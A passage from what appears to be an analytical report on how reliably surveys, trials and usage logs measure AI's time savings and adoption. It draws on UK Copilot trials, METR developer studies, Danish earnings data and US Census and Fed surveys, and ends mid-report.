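The department also watched people do set tasks with and without Copilot, and marked the results without knowing who had used it.

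| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Quality with Copilot (out of 5) | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1 | 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Only two or three people did each task in each group, so one unusually skilled person could have changed any of these averages. Still, the data analysis result is a warning about relying on self-reported savings. In the diaries, people reported that Copilot saved them 36 minutes on such tasks, even after the corrections, but the Copilot users under observation took longer and did worse than the people without it. Time alone is also a poor measure. Copilot users finished the slide almost eight minutes sooner, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the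 others.

The department found no robust evidence of higher productivity, but productivity may still have risen. Measuring it was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the department collected little data on it. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement, but the department asked only six of them.

The UK government and Microsoft presented the cross-government result with more confidence than a survey can justify. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament (2025) said the trial had used a "robust methodology". Microsoft described the 26 minutes as "a significant productivity boost", although the Government Digital Service cautions that the savings are self-reported.

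A third evaluation, at the Department for Work and Pensions, is largely inconclusive. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that staff saved 19 minutes a day. The department compared licence holders with other staff, but it had not assigned licences at random and had no data from before the trial, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*.

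### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, compared programmers' beliefs about the time AI saved them with recorded times (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years.

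Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Together, the developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They recorded how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

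Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The recorded times also came from the developers, but they are much more reliable than the estimated savings because developers can note when a task began and ended, while they can only guess how long it would have taken without AI. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how much AI would help.

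Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time. Some found working with AI less tiring, which may help explain why they thought it was faster, though Becker and colleagues consider the evidence on this unclear.

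The trial is strong evidence that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up, but much weaker evidence about how AI affects programmers' speed in general. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and these developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little to what they knew. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares the result with another coding trial, in which participants estimated a productivity gain of about 35%, less than they had achieved. AI tends to help more on small, well-defined tasks, and people may underestimate how much it helps with them.

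### What changed with newer tools

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when coding agents were becoming common. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results but calls them an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

| Developers | When they took part | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
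| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out the possibility that it had no effect. Both are probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

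For example, a developer might have nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR (2026) made the problem worse by cutting pay to $50 an hour, because developers then lost more by accepting tasks they disliked. Some abandoned tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned without AI. People who ran agents also found it hard to record their time, because they often did other work while an agent ran. Ordinary employees who work this way would also find it hard to say how many hours an agent had saved.

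Similar selection occurred in the original trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* about holding back some important or daunting tasks. The same participant found the later models far more capable. METR also thinks developers were probably saving more time in early 2026 than in early 2025. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor estimate for the tools of December 2026.

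METR has since run a test of newer models that didn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that newer models help more on such a task, but it doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with no AI.

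AI may also be speeding up whole organisations. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the data. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

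None of these results shows whether the gap between believed and measured time savings has closed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower answers, between 1.4 and 2 times, when asked how much more valuable their work had become. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller increases in value than any other group. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

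There is therefore reason to suspect that people still overestimate how much time AI saves them, but no recent trial has compared estimated and measured savings on the same tasks without the selection problem. AI may now save them some time, and overestimating that saving would be a much smaller mistake than believing AI saved time when it slowed them down.

### What Copilot logs recorded

For some office work, usage logs can replace employees' estimates. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Some workers in each firm received Copilot by lottery, and Microsoft's software recorded how everyone spent their time in its email, meeting and document programs.

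| Hours per week | Average before the trial | Effect of receiving Copilot | Effect of using it regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Writing in Word | 1.6 | No significant change | No significant change |

"Regularly" here means in at least half of the weeks. Workers with Copilot answered about as many email conversations as before, but in less time. They did not complete significantly more documents.

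An average saving of 1.3 hours a week on email alone is about 15 minutes per working day. This makes the UK survey's 26 minutes more plausible, although the people and the versions of Copilot differed. The trial may understate how much time AI can save, because the other group could still use tools such as ChatGPT.

On the other hand, the logged figures may overstate how much email time people saved. They include short gaps between emails, so someone who dealt with messages in fewer blocks could appear to save more time than they did. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the lottery and several published null results make the study more convincing than a typical vendor survey.

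### Where the saved time goes

Employees rarely turn saved time directly into extra output that a company can count. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024. Of those who used AI chatbots, 85% said they used the saved time for other tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the task they had sped up. Fewer than 10% reported taking more breaks or leisure.

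The last figure may be too low, since employees may not want to say in a survey that they are working less. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, nearly a quarter of the reduction in email time came from outside normal working hours. An employee who no longer answers email at nine in the evening saves time, but the company gets no extra output from it.

AI also creates work. Checking output and making sure that people follow the rules on AI made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra work because of AI, mostly to monitor or respond to students' use of it.

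Often one employee saves time with AI and another has to fix the result. Suppose AI saves an employee 60 minutes on a report, but the employee spends 15 minutes checking it. A colleague then needs 20 extra minutes to understand it. If one report in ten also contains a mistake that takes three hours to correct, that adds an average of 18 minutes per report. The employee will honestly report saving 45 minutes, but the company saves an average of only seven.

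The data Seven cites on 22,000 developers fits this pattern, with steep rises in review times and incidents. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, bugs per developer also rose, and all three increases were several times larger in percentage terms than the gains individual developers still got from AI. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove a net loss. If a team spends one hour a week on bugs, doubling that adds an hour, while a 10% gain on 30 hours of other work saves three.

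Checking work sometimes takes less time with AI. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, people said that half of the emails they wrote with Copilot took less time to check than usual. For slides and code, about 30% of cases took longer. A company could get a better estimate of time saved by asking the people who receive AI-assisted work as well as those who produce it.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate overstatement

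METR's 16 developers almost certainly believed their estimates, which were off by 39 points. They had little reason to lie, because they earned the same hourly rate whether or not AI helped and had no employer who wanted to hear that it did.

Employees have more to gain from a high estimate. Some exaggerate their AI use to please a manager, and they can exaggerate the benefit for the same reason. Others may fear losing a tool they like. In the cross-government trial, 82% of users did not want to return to working without Copilot, so they had an interest in its success. But the Department for Business and Trade found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and users it had chosen at random. This suggests that volunteers' enthusiasm did not explain the favourable answers, though people in both groups may have wanted to keep their licences.

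Employees can also like a tool that saves them little time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, although around 60% reported saving less than an hour, apparently per week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied despite saving only 30 minutes a week. They may have valued something else, such as doing less tedious work.

Anonymous surveys should reduce deliberate overstatement, but they cannot correct for employees who misjudge their own speed. To correct for that, a company has to time real tasks with and without AI. Honest errors can also go in either direction, as the two coding trials show, whereas employees who misreport deliberately do so in the direction their incentives favor.

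As another check, METR suggests finding out how much people would give up to keep their AI tools. In its survey, the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep access for one month. Respondents didn't actually have to give up the money, so METR proposes taking access away from some people. Even a real payment would not measure time saved, because someone might pay for easier work as well as faster work.

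### Danish earnings and the case that savings are real

If AI saves employees a lot of time, their pay might eventually rise. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish records of earnings and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on earnings or hours by December 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or people who reported large productivity gains.

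The reported savings may still be real. The earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported average time savings of 3%, which TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* gives more exactly as 2.8%, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week. If employers had passed all of that on in higher pay, the study would have detected it. If they had passed on half, earnings would have risen by only 1.4%, which is within the study's margin of error. Recorded hours would not change if employees finished one task early and started another.

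The null result is harder to dismiss for people who claimed large gains. Someone who saved more than an hour a day would free at least 13% of an eight-hour day, and could be expected to earn a little more after two years. But pay depends on many things, and employers may not have known about the extra time or may have kept the benefit themselves. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the study, recommends combining surveys with administrative records, since either can mislead on its own.

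Output measures can also miss benefits. A civil servant may use the time to think more carefully about a policy, and a dyslexic employee may find writing less exhausting. Tasks that employees would not have done without AI are harder to value. If a researcher spends two hours with AI on such a task, making a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand, a survey about speed might count eight hours saved, while the Department for Business and Trade's method would count two hours lost. The first figure overstates the benefit, and the second understates it if anyone found the chart useful.

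Companies may also need time to benefit. Economists call this the "productivity J-curve": a new technology seems to bring little gain, or even a loss, while firms spend time on training and reorganising work. Humlum and Vestergaard found signs of this in Denmark, where many of the new AI tasks involved fitting chatbots into existing work. This is a reasonable explanation for weak results in 2024. If employees' reports are right and firms are learning to use the time saved, later records should show higher output, lower costs or shorter hours.

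## National statistics on how many firms and workers use AI

According to US surveys, 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, 41% of workers used it, and 78% of the labour force had an employer that used it. Gaming probably changes these rates very little, because a respondent who says yes counts once, however many prompts they send. Statistics on how often people use AI, or how much companies spend on it, are more vulnerable to gaming.

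### Who answers each survey

The main source on firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau sends it every two weeks to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample, so each business receives it once every 12 weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). About 20,000 businesses, or one in ten, answer each time (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note). One person answers for the whole business and says whether it used AI in the last two weeks.

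The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, asks those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share saying yes rose from 33.3% in August 2024 to 45.2% in May 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The share was lower in August 2026, at 40.5%, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

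That fall of 4.7 points is larger than any quarterly rise in the series. Sampling error is a likelier explanation than the end of tokenmaxxing, although the fall came just as companies were capping token use. 4.7% of employed adults is roughly seven million people, far more than the office staff of the companies known to have ranked employees or set them quotas, and the Census rate rose over the same months.

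In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty asked senior executives about AI. Allen reports that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI, and 54% at firms that used large language models. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider project, which covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

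Each August, the New York Fed asks firms in New York and northern New Jersey whether they used AI in their business processes in the past six months. In 2026, 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers said yes, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The survey did not count firms that used AI only to search for information. Its rates are still more than double the Census rate, partly because it covers a longer period, so a firm that stopped using AI in April could still say yes in August.

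| Series | Who or what it covers | Late 2025 or nearest | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | US firms with employees | 18% (December) | 25.0% (two weeks to 1 November 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers aged 18–64 | 40.7% (November) | 40.5% (August 2026) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US firms, weighted by employment | 78% (November) | The same |
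| New York Fed, service firms | New York and northern New Jersey | 40% (August) | 61% (August 2026) |
| New York Fed, manufacturers | New York and northern New Jersey | 26% (August) | 51% (August 2026) |

The latest Census figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the bureau's results.

### Counting firms or counting people

US firms with at least 250 employees are the most likely to use AI. In the Census surveys up to early October 2026, an average of 40.7% of them said they did, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees. The larger firms make up only 0.9% of all US firms but employ 56% of workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of the total and employ about 27% of workers.

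Suppose an economy has ten firms. Nine have 20 employees each and one has 620, for a total of 800. The large firm and one small firm use AI, and half of their employees use it themselves.

| What the survey counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 640 of 800 | 80% |
| Workers who use AI | 320 of 800 | 40% |

All three rates in the example are correct, and they happen to be close to the real 18%, 78% and 41%. But weighting explains less of the real disagreement than the example suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that the Census rate rises from 18% of firms to 32% when the same answers are weighted by employment. That closes 14 of the 60 points between the Census and executive surveys. Allen had expected firm size to account for "a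 considerable share" of the gap.

Some of the other 46 points may come from who answers. Executives may know of uses that the person filling in a Census form does not, or may be more willing to call something AI. Allen notes that 10–11% of Census respondents did not know whether their business used AI, but even if all of those businesses did, the firm rate would rise only to about 29%. Census respondents had also answered a much narrower question for two years, and Allen suggests they may still think the bureau is asking only about substantial use.

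### The Census question changes in November 2025

In September 2023, the U.S. Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It chose that wording to capture significant use rather than simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Adoption was 3.8% in the first results (*Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*, 2023) and about 10% by autumn 2025.

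The bureau's interviews with respondents found that many had misunderstood the question about using AI to produce goods or services. Some did not think of their business as producing goods or services, so they assumed the question did not apply. Others first answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. On 17 November 2025 the bureau began asking instead whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions". In the first results under the new wording, 17.3% of businesses said they did.

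The jump happened because the question changed. According to Allen's figures, it was proportionally largest in manufacturing, where the rate rose from about 5% to 12%. In professional services, the rate rose from about 23% to 33%. The difference makes sense because a factory may use AI in its sales office but not on the production line, whereas a consultant's research and writing are the service the firm sells.

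The change left the bureau with two series that analysts cannot join. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling among large companies, from around 14% to 12%. Willison updated it a year later and found a rise from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October, but these figures cover only the new wording, so they cannot be used to tell whether the earlier dip was real, noise or a result of the narrow question. If the bureau had randomly assigned half of firms to each version for a few rounds, analysts could have estimated the effect of the wording and linked the two series.

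Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, had argued for nearly a year that the old question missed most business use. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Kharazian writes that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed changing the question because it would no longer be possible to track growth since 2023. Kharazian thought the change was worth losing that comparison, because much of America's work happens in back offices and AI was already changing that work.

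The new question gives a better estimate of how many firms use AI for anything, but the old one would have been better for following a trend. The old rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, so Kharazian overstates the case in saying that it "refused to budge". The new wording also makes trivial use more likely to count. A business where one person asked a chatbot to polish an email could reasonably answer yes, although the bureau had first tried to exclude such cases.

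The bureau changed the wording again for surveys collected from 19 October 2026, after an executive order by President Trump. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this is the new name for AI, and gives a different list of examples. The national rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. These changes are within the normal variation between surveys.

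The share of US businesses that did not know whether they used AI rose to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). The article adds that nobody has established a link between the rise and the new name. Confusion is a plausible cause, but the rise does not seem to have greatly reduced the number of firms that say they use AI.

### What European surveys add

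Eurostat's survey is much broader, asking European firms whether they use any of eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, for any purpose. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Bick and four colleagues use the European data to show how much the old Census question could have missed. Only about 21% of AI-using firms in the EU used it for production, compared with 35% for marketing and sales and 31% for organising business processes.

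On average, the share of European firms that used AI for any purpose was five times the share that used it for production. In early 2025, about 7% of US firms said they used AI to produce goods or services. If the European relationship held in the United States, about 34% of firms would have been using AI for some purpose. But when the Census Bureau asked about use in any business function later that year, 17% of firms reported it. Projecting from the October 2025 production figure of 10% gives 45%, which makes the gap even wider.

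The St. Louis Fed suggests that a list of eight technologies jogs people's memories in a way that one general question does not. Two special Census questionnaires with longer lists also found higher rates, which supports this explanation. The phrase "producing goods or services" may also be broader than "production processes". A US law firm that used AI to draft contracts could say yes to the first, so the 7% may already have included some uses that European firms would report elsewhere. The European comparison shows that the old US question was too narrow, but the 34% is an unreliable estimate of the true rate.

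European data also allow a comparison of workers' and firms' answers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used face-to-face interviews from 2024 with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries and found that 12% used generative AI at work. Among EU employees at organisations similar to those in Eurostat's survey, the figure was 13.8%, almost the same as the 13.5% of firms that told Eurostat they used AI.

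The close match is partly luck. If one employee in a firm of 100 uses AI, the firm counts as an adopter even though 99% of its workers don't use it, so the two rates need not be equal. The correlation of 0.86 across 303 combinations of country and industry is better evidence. Workers usually reported high use in the same countries and industries as firms did, so it is unlikely that either group's answers were mostly invented, although workers and managers in a fashionable industry could both exaggerate. The interviews also took place before the usage mandates of 2025 and 2026.

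Wording also affects workers' answers. Henseke cites a telephone survey from 2024 and 2025 in which 30% of EU workers said they had used "AI-powered tools" for work at least once in 12 months. The share was 12% in the face-to-face survey, which asked about tools such as ChatGPT. The question and the period account for this 18-point difference, which is far larger than any plausible effect of gaming on a national rate.

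### What a paid subscription proves

Ramp's index avoids the problem of wording by counting a business as an adopter if its payments include an AI product or service. The adoption rate was 46.6% in December 2025. By September 2026 it was more than half, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

Ramp's data cover only the companies that pay through it, which are not a random sample of US firms, although FRED Blog describes the result as more than half "of all businesses". It seems unlikely that half of all firms were paying for AI when only a quarter told the Census Bureau that they had used it in the last two weeks. Unused subscriptions could explain some of the difference, but the mix of companies on Ramp probably explains more.

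A payment, like a seat licence, shows that a company bought AI but not that anyone used it. Ramp's index counts a firm with one unused chatbot subscription the same as a firm that has built its customer service around AI. The index can also miss companies that use AI without paying for it separately. Ramp put Google's share of businesses at 4.3% but said this was probably too low, because many companies get Gemini at no extra charge with their office software.

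Data on what firms pay for AI tools are a useful check on surveys, because a company that exaggerates its AI use in a survey rarely buys tools just to support the claim. These data are most informative over time, since a subscription renewed for a second year is better evidence of use than a new one.

### How gaming could reach the national figures

Employees under a quota could inflate the adoption rate in the Real-Time Population Survey only if they say they use AI when all they send it is filler prompts. Employees who pad their counts but also use AI for real work would truthfully answer yes anyway.

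In a hypothetical group of 100 workers, 40 use AI for real work. Each of the 40 sends 50 prompts a month, and 12 of them use AI every workday. A company that employs 25 of the 100 workers, including 20 of the AI users, then sets a quota of 100 prompts a month per worker. Its 20 users each add 50 filler prompts, and its five non-users each send 100. Four of the 25 spread their filler prompts across every workday and become daily users.

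| Measure | Real use | With filler | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI | 40 | 45 | 13% |
| Workers who use it every workday | 12 | 16 | 33% |
| Prompts per month | 2,000 | 3,500 | 75% |

In this example, the adoption rate is off by five points only because a quarter of the workforce has a quota and every non-user in that group submits only filler. No source gives the real share of US workers with a numerical quota. If it were 5% and everything else stayed the same, the rate would be off by one point.

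Firm surveys are even less sensitive to gaming. A business needs only one real use of AI in two weeks to answer yes, so a large company where employees pad their prompts would almost certainly qualify without the padding. Large companies also have little weight in the Census rate. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms, and 40.7% of them said yes in October 2026. If all those answers were wrong, correcting them would lower the national rate by about 0.37 of a percentage point.

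The employment-weighted rate is far more sensitive because these firms employ 56% of workers. If one in ten of them wrongly said yes, and those firms were of typical size for the group, the rate would be nearly six points too high. An executive could say yes after reading a dashboard that counts one-click users as active, but that answer would be false only if nobody at the firm made real use of AI, which is unlikely in a company of that size.

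Dashboards could distort survey results more when the survey asks how many employees use AI. The New York Fed asked firms this, and among those using AI, the median share of workers who used it was 17% at service firms and 7% at manufacturers. If managers took the number from a count of active users, it could be far too high. The low answers suggest that few managers did this, or that the dashboards also showed low usage.

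Managers may also be unaware of some AI use. If 61% of service firms use AI, and 17% of the workers at each of those firms use it, about 10% of service workers would be users, compared with 40.5% of all workers in the national survey. This comparison is rough because the 17% is a median, not an average, and small firms count as much as large ones. Still, the low figures suggest that managers did not greatly exaggerate AI use to impress the New York Fed.

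Hidden use probably causes larger errors in the Census survey than gaming does. Bonney and colleagues found that employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. In at least 5% of firms, workers were using AI that the main question missed. Some other firms had adopted AI although no workers used it in their tasks. Some of these probably run automated systems, such as a website chatbot, but a firm with unused licences could also be in this group.

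### Frequency, hours and spending

Questions about how often workers use AI are easier to game. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their job, but 35.2% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily that week. Employees who would normally use AI twice a week could join the daily group by pasting in one prompt each morning. Their answers would be true, but the statistic would overstate how much they rely on AI.

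The general public has also begun to use AI much more often. The share of US adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos that Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. The rise coincided with the peak of tokenmaxxing but is much too large for tokenmaxxing to explain. The poll covers all adults and AI use for any purpose, and the increase of 11 percentage points represents nearly 30 million people.

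Estimates of hours spent using AI depend on workers' memory and honesty. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that the technology accounted for 6.3% of all work hours in May 2026. The August figure was 5.3%. Filler prompts hardly affect these estimates, because pasting 150 of them takes only about 0.2% of a full-time worker's month. A bigger risk is that people exaggerate, reporting ten hours instead of five, or count the time an agent ran while they did something else. The survey's estimate of time saved has the same weakness, because Bick, Blandin and Deming calculate it in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* from ranges that users choose.

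Spending is the measure most exposed to gaming when companies pay by the token. A company whose employees leave agents running overnight still counts as one adopter in Ramp's index, but its bill may double. In the executive survey, by contrast, executives reported their own AI use. According to Allen, 35% used it for up to an hour a week and 29% for between one and five hours. Yotzov and colleagues found an average of 1.5 hours among executives in four countries. These numbers are modest, so the executives do not seem to have been competing to appear busy with AI.

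### Pressure to say yes

Social desirability bias is the tendency of survey respondents to give answers that make them look good. Allen thinks it may explain some of the disagreement between US surveys, and that its direction has probably reversed. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies were worried about security, so employees and managers had a reason not to report using AI. More recently, senior leaders may have felt pressure to present AI as making their companies more efficient, which would raise reported AI use, particularly in surveys of executives.

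Allen does not estimate the size of the effect and calls for more research. A finding from Yotzov and colleagues is evidence against a large effect. About nine in ten executives said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. People who claim to use AI because it sounds efficient would probably claim some benefit too. The executives did expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, but a forecast is easier to make than a claim about past results, which colleagues could check.

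Firms' plans give another weak test of whether they exaggerate their AI use. A July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared how many businesses expected to use AI with how many did six months later. According to TechInformed, businesses overestimated growth in 2023, expecting an increase of more than a quarter when the actual rise was 14%. By late 2025 their expectations were nearly right. Over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. If many firms had been announcing AI plans for show, reported use would probably have been lower than expected, unless the same firms also exaggerated their use.

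Workers have less reason to exaggerate or hide their AI use in a survey their employer never sees, but employers can still influence the answers by changing how much workers use AI. Henseke notes that Bick and colleagues identified encouragement from employers as the main predictor of differences in AI use between countries. Most of that effect may reflect genuine use, since training and access to tools make AI easier to use. But encouragement could also include quotas that lead workers to use AI only to meet them, and the national rates do not distinguish this from genuine use.

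Nobody appears to have matched workers' answers in a national survey with their usage logs, so there is no direct estimate of how many workers who report using AI use it only for filler. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) links answers from the Real-Time Population Survey to the tasks for which people use AI. It describes adoption as "widespread but shallow", with fewer than half of workers using AI in most occupations and tasks. The survey could easily add a question about whether employers set usage targets. This would bring researchers closer to an estimate by letting them see whether workers with targets report more daily use without reporting more tasks.

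## How false adoption figures distort estimates of productivity

Economists often estimate what AI adds to an economy by multiplying the share of work it affects by the productivity gain in that work. Counting people who don't really use AI can make the estimate too high, and missing people who hide their use can make it too low. For the United States as a whole, both errors are probably smaller than the uncertainty about how much AI helps its users.

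### Share of work times gain

If AI affects 10% of all work and makes that work 20% more productive, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 2%. This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one activity raises overall productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. Some estimates are of labour productivity (output per hour worked) and others are of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output for a given amount of labour and capital together. The same time saving gives a lower figure for TFP, because labour is only part of the cost of production.

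The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known early estimate of AI's effect on productivity in 2024. He used expert assessments to calculate that firms could profitably use AI for 4.6% of tasks, weighted by wages. Early trials with call-centre staff and writers suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs, and labour made up 57% of the cost of the affected work. Multiplying these three figures gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.7% over ten years. The version he published in 2025 also found modest gains. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives as one reason that most evidence on savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI.

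*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same formula and gets about 20%, or 28 times as much. It replaces the 27% gain with 175.1%, a projection from experiments on how much more people get done with more powerful models, which raises the estimate by a factor of 6.5. The remaining factor of 4.3 comes from applying the gain to all 19.9% of tasks that AI could affect, not just those that would be profitable to automate. Allowing for better models is reasonable, since Acemoglu's evidence came from very early tools, but the 20% estimate also assumes that all of those tasks are worth automating.

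Filler prompts cannot distort either estimate, because neither uses a count of how many people use AI.

### Hours that workers say they save

In November 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked people who had used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Users reported saving 5.4% of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). The average for all workers was 1.4%, counting non-users as saving nothing.

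AI users tend to earn more than other workers, so weighting the savings by wages raised the figure to 1.9%. Multiplying that by Acemoglu's 57% gave a productivity gain of 1.1%. Multiplying the wage-weighted share of hours in which workers used AI (about 5.7%) by their productivity gain in those hours (about 33%) also gives 1.9%.

The reported saving has since grown to 2.17% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to the latest data from Bick and colleagues. They last converted savings into productivity in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, where a saving of 1.6% of hours implied 1.3% higher labour productivity, according to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. At the same ratio, a saving of 2.17% would imply about 1.8% higher productivity.

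Nearly all of this growth came from additional users. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 27% of workers in late 2024 had used AI for their job in the previous week. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share at 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing the total saving by the share of users gives a saving of about 5.2% of each user's hours in 2024 and 5.5% in 2026.

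The 2.17% estimate would be too high if many of the new users sent only filler, because they could not report saving no time. The lowest answer is "less than 1 additional hour". If the researchers count that answer as half an hour, each false user would add a saving of 1.25% of a 40-hour week. The estimate would then be too high by about 0.01 percentage points if 1% of all workers were false users, and by only 0.13 points if 10% were.

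Misjudged time savings are a bigger risk to the estimate. If real users save half as much time as they think, the 2.17% falls to 1.1%. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged by even more, believing AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The question may also become harder to answer as AI becomes routine, because people have to imagine a week without AI and no longer remember one. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, expects firms' assessments of AI's effects to become less reliable for a similar reason.

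### Estimates from conversations with Claude

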